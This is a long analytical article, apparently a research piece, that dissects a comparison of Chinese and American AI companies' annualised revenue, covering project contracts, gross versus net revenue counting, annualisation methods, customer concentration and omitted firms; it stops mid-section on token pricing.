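Zhipu's early dependence on projects was common in China. *Where China's AI models really make money*, written by LeadLeo Research Institute and published by The Bamboo Works, describes Chinese suppliers as earning mainly from cloud platforms, project contracts and selling computing power. Since Chinese consumers pay little, a company that needs income soon has reason to seek large organisations that can pay more.

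Demand from such organisations rose quickly in 2025. In *Chinese AI Developer Zhipu's First Half Revenue Grew Fourfold*, Liu and Osawa link the rise partly to DeepSeek's release of its R1 model that January, which prompted a surge of interest among municipal governments and businesses. Zhipu had earned only $42 million in all of 2024, so a few city contracts could noticeably change its results.

Rui Ma, co-founder of Tech Buzz China, said in ForkLog that Chinese start-ups aim for quick profits and often choose short-term projects such as government contracts, because winning consumers and companies around the world takes far more capital, which is hard to raise in China. Her comment dates from the 2025 ranking of AI applications. The Hong Kong listings and Zhipu's later fundraising have since eased the shortage of capital for at least some start-ups, which may be one reason Zhipu could give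 up installation work.

Alibaba and ByteDance also take on custom work. In May 2026 Alibaba Cloud began working with Tongji Hospital to train models for medical imaging and research, and Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud division, is developing financial models with the investment bank China International Capital Corporation. Cheryl Wu and Anson Ho, whose report appears on Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* page, count enterprise and government solutions among five ways Chinese AI companies make money. According to 张, they consider the two large groups better placed than the start-ups to sustain such work because both groups already have many business customers and their own cloud infrastructure.

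Income from contracts like these is hard to divide into one-off and recurring. The hospital may pay once for training a model and then every month for the computing that runs it. If Alibaba hosts the model, the monthly payments could look much like ordinary API or cloud revenue. 张 describes ByteDance's $4 billion and Alibaba's $2.4 billion as mainly MaaS revenue, which suggests that these figures exclude most project fees but may include some.

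### Commitments, credits and government contracts in the United States

American companies also have irregular income. *Do Chinese AI models threaten Anthropic*, by the Finnish fund manager Evli, cites Bloomberg as the source for how Anthropic's $65 billion figure was calculated, which was by multiplying July's revenue by twelve. The effect of a large contract on such a figure depends on how much of the contract is counted as revenue that month.

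A customer might commit in July to spend $36 million with Anthropic or OpenAI over three years. Signing the contract adds nothing to July's revenue, because the company has not yet delivered anything. Contract-based ARR would rise by $12 million at once. ARR calculated as one month's revenue times twelve would rise by that much only when the customer was using $1 million of service a month. If the customer used $200,000 in the first month, this figure would rise by only $2.4 million, so long commitments can make it too low.

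Prepaid credits work in a similar way if the company counts revenue and not cash. A developer who buys $1.2 million of API credits in July and uses $100,000 of them that month adds $100,000 to July's revenue and $1.2 million to ARR. The remaining $1.1 million stays in the accounts as an obligation until the developer uses the credits or they expire. If the company annualised its cash receipts instead, the same purchase would add $14.4 million to ARR.

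Anthropic's run rate closely matches its third-quarter accounts, which would be unlikely if prepayments or unfulfilled commitments made up much of the July figure. Zhipu uses orders, so these could more easily inflate its ARR, particularly in August, when it reopened sales of its Coding Plan. A $1,200 payment for a year's plan should add $1,200 to ARR, but a company that treated it as one month's sales would add $14,400. In the first half of the year, the gap between Zhipu's ARR and its platform revenue was under a fifth, so any such effect was modest then.

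Government contracts can produce recurring or one-off revenue. An agency that buys licences for its staff or pays for API use provides steady revenue. If it orders a prototype for a fixed price, the supplier may book large sums at a few points in the project. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded OpenAI and Anthropic contracts worth up to $200 million each. If each company had, quite unrealistically, booked the full $200 million in the month that the comparison uses, multiplying by twelve would have turned the two contracts into $4.8 billion of the $105 billion. Removing them would raise the ratio from 10.2% to 10.7%. Even a very large government order has little effect on the figures for companies of this size, whereas one such contract would have exceeded Zhipu's entire revenue for 2025.

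### Whether Rhodium adjusted the figures

iFeng, China Money Network and 虎嗅网 do not mention Rhodium Group adjusting any of the nine figures for one-off income in their accounts of the comparison, though 虎嗅网 cautions that the companies have different kinds of business. If Rhodium made no adjustment, the total depends on what each company chose to annualise.

This probably matters little for the start-ups, since Zhipu had the best-known installation business among them and seems to have left it out. ByteDance and Alibaba are harder to judge. If a tenth of their combined $6.4 billion were annualised project fees, removing it would lower the ratio from 10.2% to 9.6%. The ratio would fall to 8% only if about $2.3 billion of the Chinese total were one-off income, which is more than a third of what the two groups report.

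## Consumer subscriptions, API use and advertising

Even without project fees, an AI company's monthly revenue combines payments from subscribers, who pay again each month unless they cancel, developers, who pay for what they use, and advertisers, who pay to reach people using a free product. ARR multiplies the latest month's revenue from all three by twelve.

### One month of each kind of income

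Suppose a company takes $1 million in August from each of four groups of customers.

| August sales of $1 million | Added to ARR | What keeps the income coming |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 monthly subscriptions at $20 | $12 million | Subscribers do not cancel |
| 5,000 annual plans at $200, paid upfront | $1 million | Customers renew next August |
| 500 billion API tokens at $2 per million | $12 million | Developers send as many requests at the same price |
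| 200 million advertisements at $5 per thousand | $12 million | Users keep coming and advertisers keep paying as much |

An annual plan that costs $200 counts as $200 of ARR, because the company spreads the payment over twelve months, while a plan that costs $20 a month counts as $240. When a customer switches from monthly to annual payment, ARR therefore falls by $40, even though the company receives the full year's payment upfront.

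The $12 million figure for monthly subscriptions is right only if new customers replace the ones who leave. Without replacements, the August group pays $8.7 million over the following twelve months if 5% of subscribers cancel each month, and $6.5 million if 10% do. API customers can stop overnight, but they can also spend more without signing anything. If the same developers raised their usage by 5% a month, they would pay $16.7 million over the year. API income is harder to predict than subscription income, but it isn't necessarily worth less.

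A model that lowers the cost per task can reduce API revenue, while subscribers keep paying the same fee. Anthropic says its Claude Opus 5.5 model cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A developer running the same tasks through the API then pays about 40% less, and Anthropic's ARR falls unless usage grows.

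Advertising income depends on audience size and the season. Advertisers usually spend more before the year-end holidays, and in China before the shopping festival on 11 November, so a November figure multiplied by twelve would be too high even for a product with a steady audience.

Anthropic reportedly calculates its ARR by multiplying usage-based sales from the last 28 days by 13 and adding monthly subscription income times 12. Willison (2026) quotes this definition, which Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews obtained from a person familiar with the matter. Any 28-day period has 20 weekdays, so 13 of them have 260, almost exactly a year's worth. July 2026 had 23 weekdays, so multiplying that month's usage income by 12 assumes a year with 276. If customers used Claude only on weekdays, this would overstate Anthropic's usage income by about 6%, or $3 billion of its $65 billion ARR. The 28-day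 method avoids this error, but it doesn't account for customers who may leave.

To judge how secure the revenue is, an investor needs to know the cancellation and renewal rates for subscriptions and, for API sales, how much last year's customers are spending this year. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money*, published before Anthropic's S-1, also wanted to know how much usage customers had committed to by contract and how much revenue came from the largest customers.

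### The revenue mix at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI was mainly a consumer business until the summer of 2026. Consumers supplied about 60% of its revenue at the start of the year and businesses 40%. On 14 August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told shareholders that most revenue now came from businesses, according to IT之家's *7月环比增32%，弗莱尔称OpenAI企业业务收入已超消费者业务* (2026), which relays a CNBC report. She had earlier expected business revenue to match consumer revenue only at the end of the year. Consumer revenue grew 20% in July alone, and business revenue grew 32%.

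With the two sides nearly equal, total revenue must have grown by about a quarter in that month, against an average of about 10% a month over the past year. An ARR taken from July or August therefore depends heavily on one very good month. Later figures suggest that the gain lasted. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes a rise of nearly 50%, apparently from the previous quarter. Annualised, $10 billion a quarter is $40 billion, the figure in Rhodium's comparison. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the annualised figure at $50 billion in October. Earlier reports had it about $20 billion higher, a difference almost twice the combined ARR of all seven Chinese companies.

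Usage-based sales made up 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $13 billion of $16.3 billion, according to Franzen's (2026) account of the S-1, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. The rest came from subscriptions. The company sells no advertising, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026).

The OpenAI and Anthropic revenue splits are not directly comparable, because OpenAI divides revenue by customer type and Anthropic by billing method. For example, a company that buys ChatGPT accounts for its staff is a business customer with a subscription. Both individuals and companies pay for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

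If usage still supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in July, it accounted for about $52 billion of the two American companies' $105 billion. Much of that revenue comes from customers who have made no long-term commitment, although Anthropic has committed to pay for computing for years ahead, whether or not it uses the capacity. The Chinese total also depends heavily on usage, which supplies most of the ByteDance and Alibaba figures. Giving usage revenue less weight than subscriptions would therefore reduce both totals and probably leave China's close to a tenth of the American one.

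Anthropic should lose some revenue if it enforces its own rules. Customers who broke its policies or terms of service supplied 5% to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026). Some outside experts believe that much of this revenue came from distillation, or querying a model on a huge scale to train another on its answers. The same share of $65 billion is $3.3–4.6 billion, about as much as the comparison lists for all of ByteDance.

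### How much depends on the largest customers

Rhodium Group cites spending data from Ramp, an American provider of corporate cards and payment software, to show how concentrated this business revenue is. According to 虎嗅网's account, the top 1% of customers supply 80% of business revenue at both OpenAI and Anthropic. At that ratio, the average customer in the top 1% spends about 400 times as much as the average customer in the other 99%.

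Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* reports that the median American business that paid for AI in June 2026 spent $10.59 per employee that month. Among firms using model-serving platforms, which offer many developers' models in one place, the median was $248. These firms can easily try cheaper models, but 96.4% also used OpenAI or Anthropic, so most seem to be adding suppliers rather than replacing them.

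Ramp's data covers only American businesses, so the 80% may not hold worldwide. The 1% could also be more than a handful of companies. According to *Anthropic招股书，全招了* (程, 2026), Anthropic says that more than 100,000 customers run Claude through Amazon's cloud platform Bedrock alone, and 1% of that is 1,000. Franzen reports that more than 1,900 customers each brought in at least $1 million over twelve months, and about 250 of them brought in at least $10 million.

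Anthropic's reliance on a few customers is more worrying. Its five largest supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Fried's report on the S-1. That is $8.3 billion, or about $11 billion annualized, slightly more than the combined ARR of the seven Chinese companies. If one customer with a 5% share had left in July, Anthropic's ARR would have dropped by more than $3 billion, which exceeds Alibaba's entire ARR in the comparison.

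虎嗅网 also repeats a claim that nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue comes from two programming tools, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The share is out of date and the names are a guess. 程 describes a draft of Anthropic's prospectus that lists two unnamed customers, each with 12% of revenue. 程 applies the percentages to 2025 revenue of nearly $4.6 billion, which gives about $550 million per customer. The names come from an earlier report by The Information, which put revenue from the two largest customers at about $1.2 billion in total when Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $4 billion. Some investors guessed that those customers were Cursor and Copilot.

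That report probably describes mid-2025. Anthropic's revenue was $787 million in the second quarter of that year ($3.1 billion annualized) and $1.4 billion in the third ($5.6 billion annualized). By 2026 the five largest customers together supplied only about the same share of revenue as the top two had in 2025, so the top two could still supply close to a quarter only if the other three supplied almost nothing. The risk behind the guess is still real, because both Cursor and Copilot let their users choose among several companies' models.

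### Users who pay and users who don't

ARR can come from different kinds of business, as MiniMax's accounts show. China Innovation Watch's *Zhipu and MiniMax burn $10 for every $1 in revenue* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the first nine months of 2025 at $53.4 million. MiniMax's consumer apps include Talkie, where users chat with artificial characters, and the video generator Hailuo. Its platform sells API access and services to businesses.

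| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Consumer apps | Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | 71% | 29% |
| Revenue | $37.9 million | $15.5 million |
| Gross margin | 4.7% | 69.4% |
| Gross profit | $1.8 million | $10.7 million |

The consumer apps brought in more than twice as much revenue as the platform, and would have contributed more than twice as much to ARR. But the platform earned about six times as much gross profit, because 69% of its revenue was left after direct costs, compared with less than 5% for the apps.

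The apps had about 27.6 million monthly users, of whom 1.77 million (6.4%) paid. Advertising recovers some of MiniMax's computing costs for the other 94%. According to 张, advertisements in Talkie brought in 20.9% of MiniMax's revenue, about $11 million, or roughly 60% of Talkie's revenue. Excluding advertising, the consumer business took in about $15 per paying user over the nine months.

The company's overall gross margin fell from 25% in 2025 to 18% in the first half of 2026, according to 虎嗅网. Unless the platform's share of revenue fell to about a fifth, at least one of the two margins in the table must have declined.

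ChatGPT's paying share was no higher than MiniMax's. About 5% of its roughly 900 million weekly users paid in 2025, according to figures from The Information that 张 cites, and OpenAI spent $3.9 billion a year running models for those who didn't. The share would be even lower as a percentage of monthly users, the basis for MiniMax's figure, because more people open an app in a month than in a week. OpenAI's advantage comes from its far larger audience and higher prices. ChatGPT Plus costs $20 a month, compared with about 55 yuan ($8) for Hailuo's standard plan and 79 yuan ($12) for a subscription to Zhipu's chatbot.

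MiniMax is weak evidence about Chinese consumers, though, because 73.1% of its revenue came from abroad in those nine months, and the share was still 61% in the first half of 2026. ByteDance's Doubao, with about 380 million monthly users, is better evidence. Around May 2026, ByteDance tested subscriptions at 68, 200 and 500 yuan in Apple's App Store. According to 虎嗅网, the public's first reaction was to suspect that the free version would get worse.

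If Doubao matched ChatGPT's conversion rate, with 5% of its monthly users paying 68 yuan a month, ByteDance would gain about $2.3 billion of ARR. At Chinese prices, this would narrow the gap only slightly, raising the Chinese total from 10.2% to 12.4% of the American total.

OpenAI also wants more income from its existing users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) relays a report that the company has asked employees to put short-term revenue ahead of attracting new users. If it succeeds, ARR will rise even if the number of ChatGPT users does not.

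### AI income inside other businesses

ARR leaves out money that a company earns from AI without charging for it. Doubao takes in less than 1 million yuan a day, mostly from commissions on purchases, according to 虎嗅网. That is at most $54 million a year, or little more than 1% of ByteDance's $4 billion entry. Douyin, ByteDance's video app, earns an estimated 1 billion yuan or more a day from advertising. It has up to four times as many daily users as Doubao, so it earns at least 250 times as much per user.

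ByteDance's AI probably brings in more money through Douyin than through Doubao. The company's Seedance model has made short video dramas much cheaper to produce. About 128,000 were released in the first quarter of 2026, over 95% of them AI-generated, compared with about 33,000 in all of 2025. The producers advertise on Douyin to attract viewers. According to an industry source cited by 张, advertisers of AI dramas spent about 120 million yuan a day on ByteDance's platforms at the peak.

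Over a year, the peak rate would come to $6.5 billion, more than ByteDance's whole entry in the comparison. But not all of it would be AI income, because producers advertised dramas before Seedance existed. Multiplying a peak day by 365 also has the same weakness as multiplying a peak month by twelve.

The comparison leaves out Tencent, which attributes part of its advertising growth to AI. Its marketing services revenue rose 22% in the second quarter of 2026, to 43.6 billion yuan, and the company says AI made advertisements on WeChat more effective and let it charge more for them. The quarterly increase was about 7.9 billion yuan, which is $4.7 billion when annualized. Adding the annualized increase to the Chinese total would raise the ratio to 14.7%, but some of the growth would have happened without AI, and nobody can observe how much.

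Alibaba's income from AI is harder to measure. If its AI assistant recommends shoes and the user buys them on an Alibaba shopping site, the income is counted under e-commerce. The e-commerce business's adjusted operating profit fell 44% in the financial year 2026, mainly because of a price war with JD.com and Meituan, so any gain from AI is hidden by a much larger fall in profit. Alibaba now reports its AI apps separately. In the second quarter, they had revenue of 3 billion yuan and an adjusted loss of 14 billion yuan.

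Rhodium Group treats shopping and advertising mainly as a source of money for AI investment, and warns that weak household spending in China is reducing that money. Weak spending also reduces indirect income from AI, because better recommendations are worth less when people buy less.

American companies also earn indirect income from AI. Google and Meta use AI to choose which advertisements people see, and Rhodium's comparison includes neither company. Amazon and Google also hold stakes in Anthropic. According to Rijo, Amazon booked more income from its stake than from its own advertising business in one quarter of the first half of 2026. That income was an investment gain, not sales, so it wouldn't belong in ARR either.

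Including indirect income from advertising would raise the 10% ratio substantially only if AI had added far more to advertising in China than in the United States. Google's parent company, Alphabet, and Meta reported about $425 billion of advertising revenue between them for 2024. Tencent's second-quarter rate and the estimate for Douyin come to about $80 billion a year, or 19% of that. As a rough calculation, if AI had raised advertising revenue by 5% at all four companies, counting the gain would add about $4 billion to the Chinese total and $21 billion to the American one, raising the ratio to 11.6%. Google's and Meta's advertising has grown since 2024, so the effect would be smaller.

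## What each company's figure includes

Even when customers pay directly for AI, two companies can record the same payment as different amounts of revenue. They can also annualise revenue from different periods, and a large corporate group has some freedom over which parts of its business it counts as AI. The 10% ratio is based on totals that combine figures with these differences.

### Gross and net counting

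Many businesses reach OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through a cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, which bills the customer and keeps part of the price. If a customer pays $100 and the provider keeps $20, a model developer that counts revenue gross records $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses, while one that counts it net records $80 of revenue and no expense. The developer has $80 left either way, but gross counting makes its ARR 25% higher.

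Under US accounting rules, the choice between the two methods depends on who controls the service before the customer receives it. A developer that controls it is the "principal" and records the whole payment. If the cloud provider is the principal, the developer records only what the provider passes on. Signs of control include responsibility for making the service work and freedom to set the price. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, says in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026) that Anthropic regards itself as the principal in these sales, while OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* notes that both companies follow the US rules.

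The difference is much larger under OpenAI's reported terms than in the $80 example. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* that OpenAI counts only its own 20 cents of each dollar that customers spend on its models through a cloud partner. Anthropic counts the full dollar for its own models. But OpenAI also owes Microsoft 20% of its revenue, and The Decoder reports that OpenAI states its revenue before subtracting that payment.

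| A customer spends $100 on | Revenue the developer records | The cloud company's share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, through a cloud provider | $100 | Anthropic books it as a sales and marketing cost |
| An OpenAI model, through Microsoft's Azure | about $20 | Never enters OpenAI's revenue |
| An OpenAI model, bought from OpenAI | $100 | About $20 goes to Microsoft afterwards |

The percentages vary between partnerships, so nobody outside the companies can convert one method into the other exactly. Albergotti cites a person familiar with the numbers who said gross counting would add as much as $8 billion to OpenAI's annual run rate. If OpenAI kept 20% of sales through partners, an $8 billion difference would mean that customers were spending about $10 billion a year on its models through partners and OpenAI was counting $2 billion of it.

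When Albergotti wrote in April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had nearly equal run rates, so $8 billion was enough to decide which was larger. By August, adding $8 billion to OpenAI's $40 billion would still have left it well behind Anthropic's $65 billion.

Adding $8 billion raises the American total to $113 billion and lowers the ratio of Chinese to American revenue only slightly, from 10.2% to 9.5%. The $8 billion estimate dates from the spring, when it equaled nearly a third of OpenAI's run rate. If sales through partners have grown as fast as the rest of OpenAI's business, the addition would now be about $12.8 billion and the ratio 9.1%.

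Putting Anthropic on a net basis would raise the ratio instead. If half of its sales went through cloud providers that kept 20%, its ARR would fall by $6.5 billion and the ratio would rise to 10.9%, though the one-half share is only an assumption. Anthropic's run rate agrees with the revenue in its S-1, so its accounts also use the larger, gross figure.

Gross counting can include the same revenue twice in the Chinese total. Suppose a customer pays Alibaba $100 to use a Moonshot model, and Alibaba passes $30 on to Moonshot. If Alibaba records $100 and Moonshot records $30, the Chinese total rises by $130 although the customer spent only $100. According to 虎嗅网, Rhodium says that when the cloud company in such an agreement is Chinese, the developer's share only moves existing revenue from one company to another. Zhipu expected to begin booking such shares in October, so its August figure should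 contain little or no double counting.

### Four weeks, a month or a week

OpenAI multiplies its total revenue for a recent four-week period by 13, according to a person with direct knowledge of its finances cited by The Information. This covers 52 weeks, one day short of an ordinary year. Multiplying by 12, as one would for monthly revenue, would cover only 48 weeks and reduce a $40 billion figure to $36.9 billion.

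When ARR is one calendar month's revenue times twelve, it depends partly on the length of the month. Twelve Julys total 372 days and twelve Februaries total 336. For a product that customers use every day, choosing July instead of February can therefore raise ARR by around a tenth with no change in daily sales.

Multiplying four weeks of revenue by 13 can overstate monthly subscriptions, which people pay for twelve times a year. Counting a whole $20 fee in each four-week period would give $260 a year instead of $240. Anthropic avoids this by annualising subscriptions separately. OpenAI's method also gives roughly the right answer if the company spreads each fee over the days of service, as it must in its accounts.

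The length of the period matters more when a company is growing fast. At steady growth of 17% a month, multiplying the last week's revenue by 52 gives a figure about 6% higher than multiplying the last month's by 12. At Zhipu's 55% a month, the difference is about 17%. Zhipu's weekly figure for August was at least 25% above its monthly one, so revenue in the last week must have been higher than steady growth at that rate would produce.

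MiniMax supplied only an annualized figure based on weekly revenue, $800 million. If its revenue had been growing smoothly since January, the figure based on monthly revenue would be about $740 million. Using that figure would lower the 10.2% ratio by less than 0.1 percentage points. Using Zhipu's weekly-based figure of $2 billion instead of its monthly-based $1.6 billion would raise the ratio only to 10.6%.

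### What ByteDance and Alibaba count as AI

ByteDance and Alibaba account for $6.4 billion of the $10.7 billion, but published accounts disagree about what that revenue includes. 张 describes it as mainly income from hosted models (MaaS), while EconoTimes says it includes cloud computing and other related businesses. The two articles seem to describe the same estimate, since both put six Chinese companies' revenue at about a tenth of the US companies' $105 billion. 张 names Epoch AI as the source.

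Alibaba's own results imply that the narrower description is closer to the truth. According to 张, the company earned $1.82 billion from AI-related products and $7.1 billion from AI cloud and computing services in the second quarter of 2026. Annualized, these amounts are $7.3 billion and $28.4 billion.

| Alibaba measure | Yearly rate, US$ billion | Chinese total as a share of the American total |
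|---|---|---|
| ARR in the comparison | 2.4 | 10.2% |
| AI-related products | 7.3 | 14.9% |
| AI cloud and computing services | 28.4 | 35.0% |

An ARR of $2.4 billion is too small to include all of Alibaba's cloud business, or even all of its AI products. It may still include some revenue that isn't strictly from Alibaba's own models, because MaaS customers also pay for the computing that runs the models, and Alibaba's platform offers other developers' models too. EconoTimes' description may loosely refer to this overlap.

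The 35% figure is not a fair alternative to Rhodium's ratio because it includes Alibaba's computing services, while the American total includes no cloud provider. A consistent count would also include the computing services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, but the ratio would then compare the two countries' cloud industries.

A MaaS-only figure may understate Alibaba's ARR by leaving out its AI apps, which Alibaba reports separately. OpenAI's ARR includes what people pay for ChatGPT. If the $2.4 billion includes none of the apps' revenue, adding it at the second-quarter rate would add $1.8 billion a year and raise the ratio to 11.9%.

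ByteDance's $4 billion is also a MaaS figure, but it may be a target for the whole of 2026 rather than a run rate. iFeng gives it as the ARR of ByteDance's AI business in July. According to 张, ByteDance's cloud division, Volcano Engine, had about $221 million in MaaS revenue in 2025, and ByteDance recently raised its target for 2026 to $4 billion. Semafor's *Chinese AI companies aim to serve businesses* (2026), from the end of July, likewise says the company has the highest annual AI revenue *projection* among its peers.

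The $4 billion could be ByteDance's ARR in July, its revenue target for 2026, or both. An ARR of $4 billion means $333 million of revenue in July, 18 times the monthly average for 2025. That is a steep increase, but Zhipu grew even faster, and Seedance 2.0 alone could account for nearly $150 million of July's revenue. If the $4 billion is only a target, ARR in July was probably lower. Starting from an assumed $35 million of revenue in December 2025, ByteDance would need to grow by about 32% a month to earn $4 billion in 2026. Its July ARR would then have been about $3 billion, and the ratio would be 9.2%.

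Usage gives a very rough upper limit on ByteDance's revenue from its Doubao models. In early 2025, Epoch AI multiplied the 4 trillion tokens the models handled each day by their list price and got at most $220 million a year. Actual revenue was probably much lower, because most of the tokens came from the free app. By June 2026, daily volume had passed 180 trillion tokens, according to 虎嗅网. That is 45 times the earlier usage and would be worth about $9.9 billion a year at the old prices. At those prices, ByteDance could have reached $4 billion even if customers paid for only two fifths of the tokens.

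### Disclosures, leaks and estimates

The figures also differ in who supplied them and in whether anyone can test them against accounts.

| Company | Origin of the figure | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Press reports | Accounts in the S-1, which agree |
| OpenAI | Press reports | Reported third-quarter revenue, which agrees |
| ByteDance | Press reports, possibly of a target | MaaS revenue for 2025 |
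| Alibaba | Press reports | Quarterly results, on a broader definition |
| Zhipu AI | Company, to analysts and investors | Half-year accounts, which roughly agree |
| Moonshot AI | Attributed to the company | No published accounts |
| MiniMax | Company, to investors | Half-year accounts, which fit less well |
| DeepSeek | Attributed to the company | A later press report, twice as high |
| Kuaishou (Kling) | Company executive | Quarterly revenue, which agrees |

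China Money Network describes Moonshot and DeepSeek as having "reported" their ARR, but both are private and don't have to explain how they calculated it. Even though Zhipu is listed, news about its ARR sometimes came from sources other than the company. Cheng reports that when Zhipu's ARR reached $1 billion in July, an investor told the Chinese business site 36Kr that nobody had projected $1.0–1.5 billion before the end of 2026. Investors in a company are well informed, but they also gain when others hear that it is ahead of plan.

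Anthropic, whose accounts support its figure, makes up most of the American total. Zhipu, MiniMax and Kling, the Chinese businesses whose ARR can be compared with similarly defined booked revenue, make up only about a quarter of the Chinese total. The Chinese total, which is the numerator of the 10% ratio, is therefore much less certain than the American total.

When Epoch AI counted AI revenue for 2023 and 2024 using press reports about OpenAI and Anthropic, it assumed that a reported figure could be off by about 30% in either direction, and its date by about two weeks. Suppose the same 30% margin applies to the figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek. If all four were 30% too high, the correct ratio would be about 8.4%, and if all four were 30% too low, it would be about 13.4%. The likely range is narrower, because errors in four separate figures would normally partly offset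 one another.

### Companies left out

The $10.7 billion covers seven companies, although ChinaTechNews' *China's tech giants double AI spending to $139bn* (2026) describes it as the revenue of "all of China's AI models". It excludes Tencent and Baidu, even though both develop models and sell them through their own clouds, and Rhodium Group includes both in its survey of spending.

The same article says that revenue from the AI labs covers less than 8% of this year's spending. The $10.7 billion in revenue is 7.7% of the $139 billion in spending, but the spending total includes companies whose revenue is missing, so the true share must be higher.

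Tencent is hard to add because most of the AI benefit it reports is advertising income. Baidu may also become harder to measure. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told developers in May that agents and applications would lead the next phase of AI and that model subscriptions were becoming less important, according to Huxiu (虎嗅网). Tencent and Baidu would need as much combined model revenue as ByteDance to lift the ratio to 14%.

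The missing American companies are larger. Microsoft sells OpenAI's and other developers' models through Azure and its Copilot assistants. Epoch AI cites a report that Microsoft's AI revenue was running at $13 billion a year in January 2025, more than the seven Chinese companies earned a year and a half later. Some of that revenue comes from Azure sales of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI records a fifth of those sales as its own revenue. Adding Microsoft's revenue to OpenAI's would therefore count most of these customer payments once if OpenAI's figure is net, but twice if it is gross.

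In its count for 2023 and 2024, Epoch AI included only money that outside customers paid for a company's own models, so it left out Microsoft. The same rule excluded any extra search income that Google earned by putting AI answers above its results. Google's subscriptions and API sales qualified, but the company did not report them separately. Its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, reported revenue of £1.5 billion ($1.9 billion) for 2023, but that money came from other parts of the group as payment for research.

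Epoch AI estimated Google's sales from website visits and app downloads, assuming that each visit earned as much as a visit to ChatGPT or Claude, give or take a factor of five. Its estimates for Google differed from other public estimates by 48% to 85%, compared with at most 15% for OpenAI and Anthropic. Limiting the American total to those two companies makes it incomplete but avoids including an uncertain estimate for Google.

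Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, probably matter less. At the start of 2025, Meta offered its chatbot for free, had no paid API and earned little from licensing its models, according to Epoch AI. xAI's run rate was below $1 billion before SpaceX acquired it, according to You and Bye. Adding $1 billion to the American total would lower the ratio by only a tenth of a percentage point.

An estimate of the whole market limits how much these omissions could change the comparison. You and Bye cite the research group Exponential View, which put worldwide revenue from generative AI at about $175 billion a year in June 2026, after removing double-counted payments. Subtracting the seven Chinese companies' revenue leaves about $164 billion. If all of that were American, the ratio of Chinese to American revenue would be 6.5%. Some of it belongs to other Chinese and European companies, so a full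 comparison of the two countries would probably give a somewhat higher ratio, although the market has grown since June.

### Epoch AI's count and the effect of each choice

Epoch AI's autumn 2026 report, which 张 summarises, makes nearly the same comparison as Rhodium's. It leaves out Kuaishou, uses Zhipu's September ARR of $1.8 billion instead of $1.6 billion, and puts DeepSeek at about $1 billion instead of $0.5 billion. Its six Chinese figures add up to $11.0 billion, or 10.5% of the American total. Adding Kuaishou's Kling at Rhodium's value would raise that share to 10.9%.

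Epoch AI and Rhodium give identical figures for ByteDance, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax, OpenAI and Anthropic, which suggests that both relied on the same disclosures and press reports. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than two independent estimates would provide. If ByteDance's $4 billion is a target, for example, both comparisons contain the same mistake. The only large disagreement is over DeepSeek, possibly because the figures come from different months.

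Most corrections to individual figures leave the ratio between 9% and 11%, but the choice of what to compare changes it much more. Without ByteDance and Alibaba, the Chinese side consists of four specialised developers and Kling, and the ratio falls to about 4%. This group is arguably a closer match for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are also specialised developers. But it excludes the two largest Chinese sellers of AI models, so it reflects the start-ups' position better than China's.

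| Choice | Chinese total, US$ billion | American total, US$ billion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published by Rhodium | 10.7 | 105 | 10.2% |
| Epoch AI's six Chinese companies | 11.0 | 105 | 10.5% |
| OpenAI counted gross, $8 billion added | 10.7 | 113 | 9.5% |
| Anthropic counted net, $6.5 billion removed | 10.7 | 98.5 | 10.9% |
| ByteDance's July ARR at $3 billion | 9.7 | 105 | 9.2% |
| Alibaba's AI apps added | 12.5 | 105 | 11.9% |
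| All Alibaba's AI-related products | 15.6 | 105 | 14.9% |
| Rest of the world market counted as American | 10.7 | 164 | 6.5% |
| Without ByteDance and Alibaba | 4.3 | 105 | 4.1% |

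## Why wide use of Chinese models brings little revenue

None of these adjustments measures how much people use the models. A developer that sells access by the token earns

Revenue = tokens it serves to paying customers × price per token

Chinese laboratories and investors interviewed for *Inside China's AI Monetization Engine* described their business in similar terms, as price times quantity, and both have risen together. But the number of tokens a developer sells can be far smaller than the number its model processes, because outside hosts may serve most of an open-weight model's tokens and the developer may give away many of the rest.

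### Prices

Rhodium Group's price comparison uses estimates by Artificial Analysis of what each model costs to complete a standard task. This is a better measure than price per token, because models need different amounts of text for the same job. A model that charges $1 per million tokens and uses 400,000 costs $0.40 per task, the same as one that charges $4 and uses 100,000. 虎嗅网 gives these ranges, which already include this year's price rises in China:

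| Models | Cost per standard task |
|---|---|
| Most Chinese frontier models | $0.04–0.50 |
| The best few Chinese models | $0.50–1 |
| High-end GPT models | $1–2 |
| Top Claude models | $2–4 |

Another commentary in 虎嗅网 puts the prices of Chinese models at between a tenth and a fiftieth of Claude's. The price ranges allow a wider spread, from a quarter ($0.50 against $2) to a hundredth ($0.04 against $4). The best Chinese models cost about as much as the cheaper high-end GPT models.

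Suppose an American and a Chinese developer's models each complete 500 million tasks a month, at $2 and $0.20 per task.

| | Tasks the developer charges for each month | Price per task | ARR |
|---|---|---|---|
| American developer | 500 million | $2.00 | $12 billion |
| Chinese developer, serving every user itself | 500 million | $0.20 | $1.2 billion |
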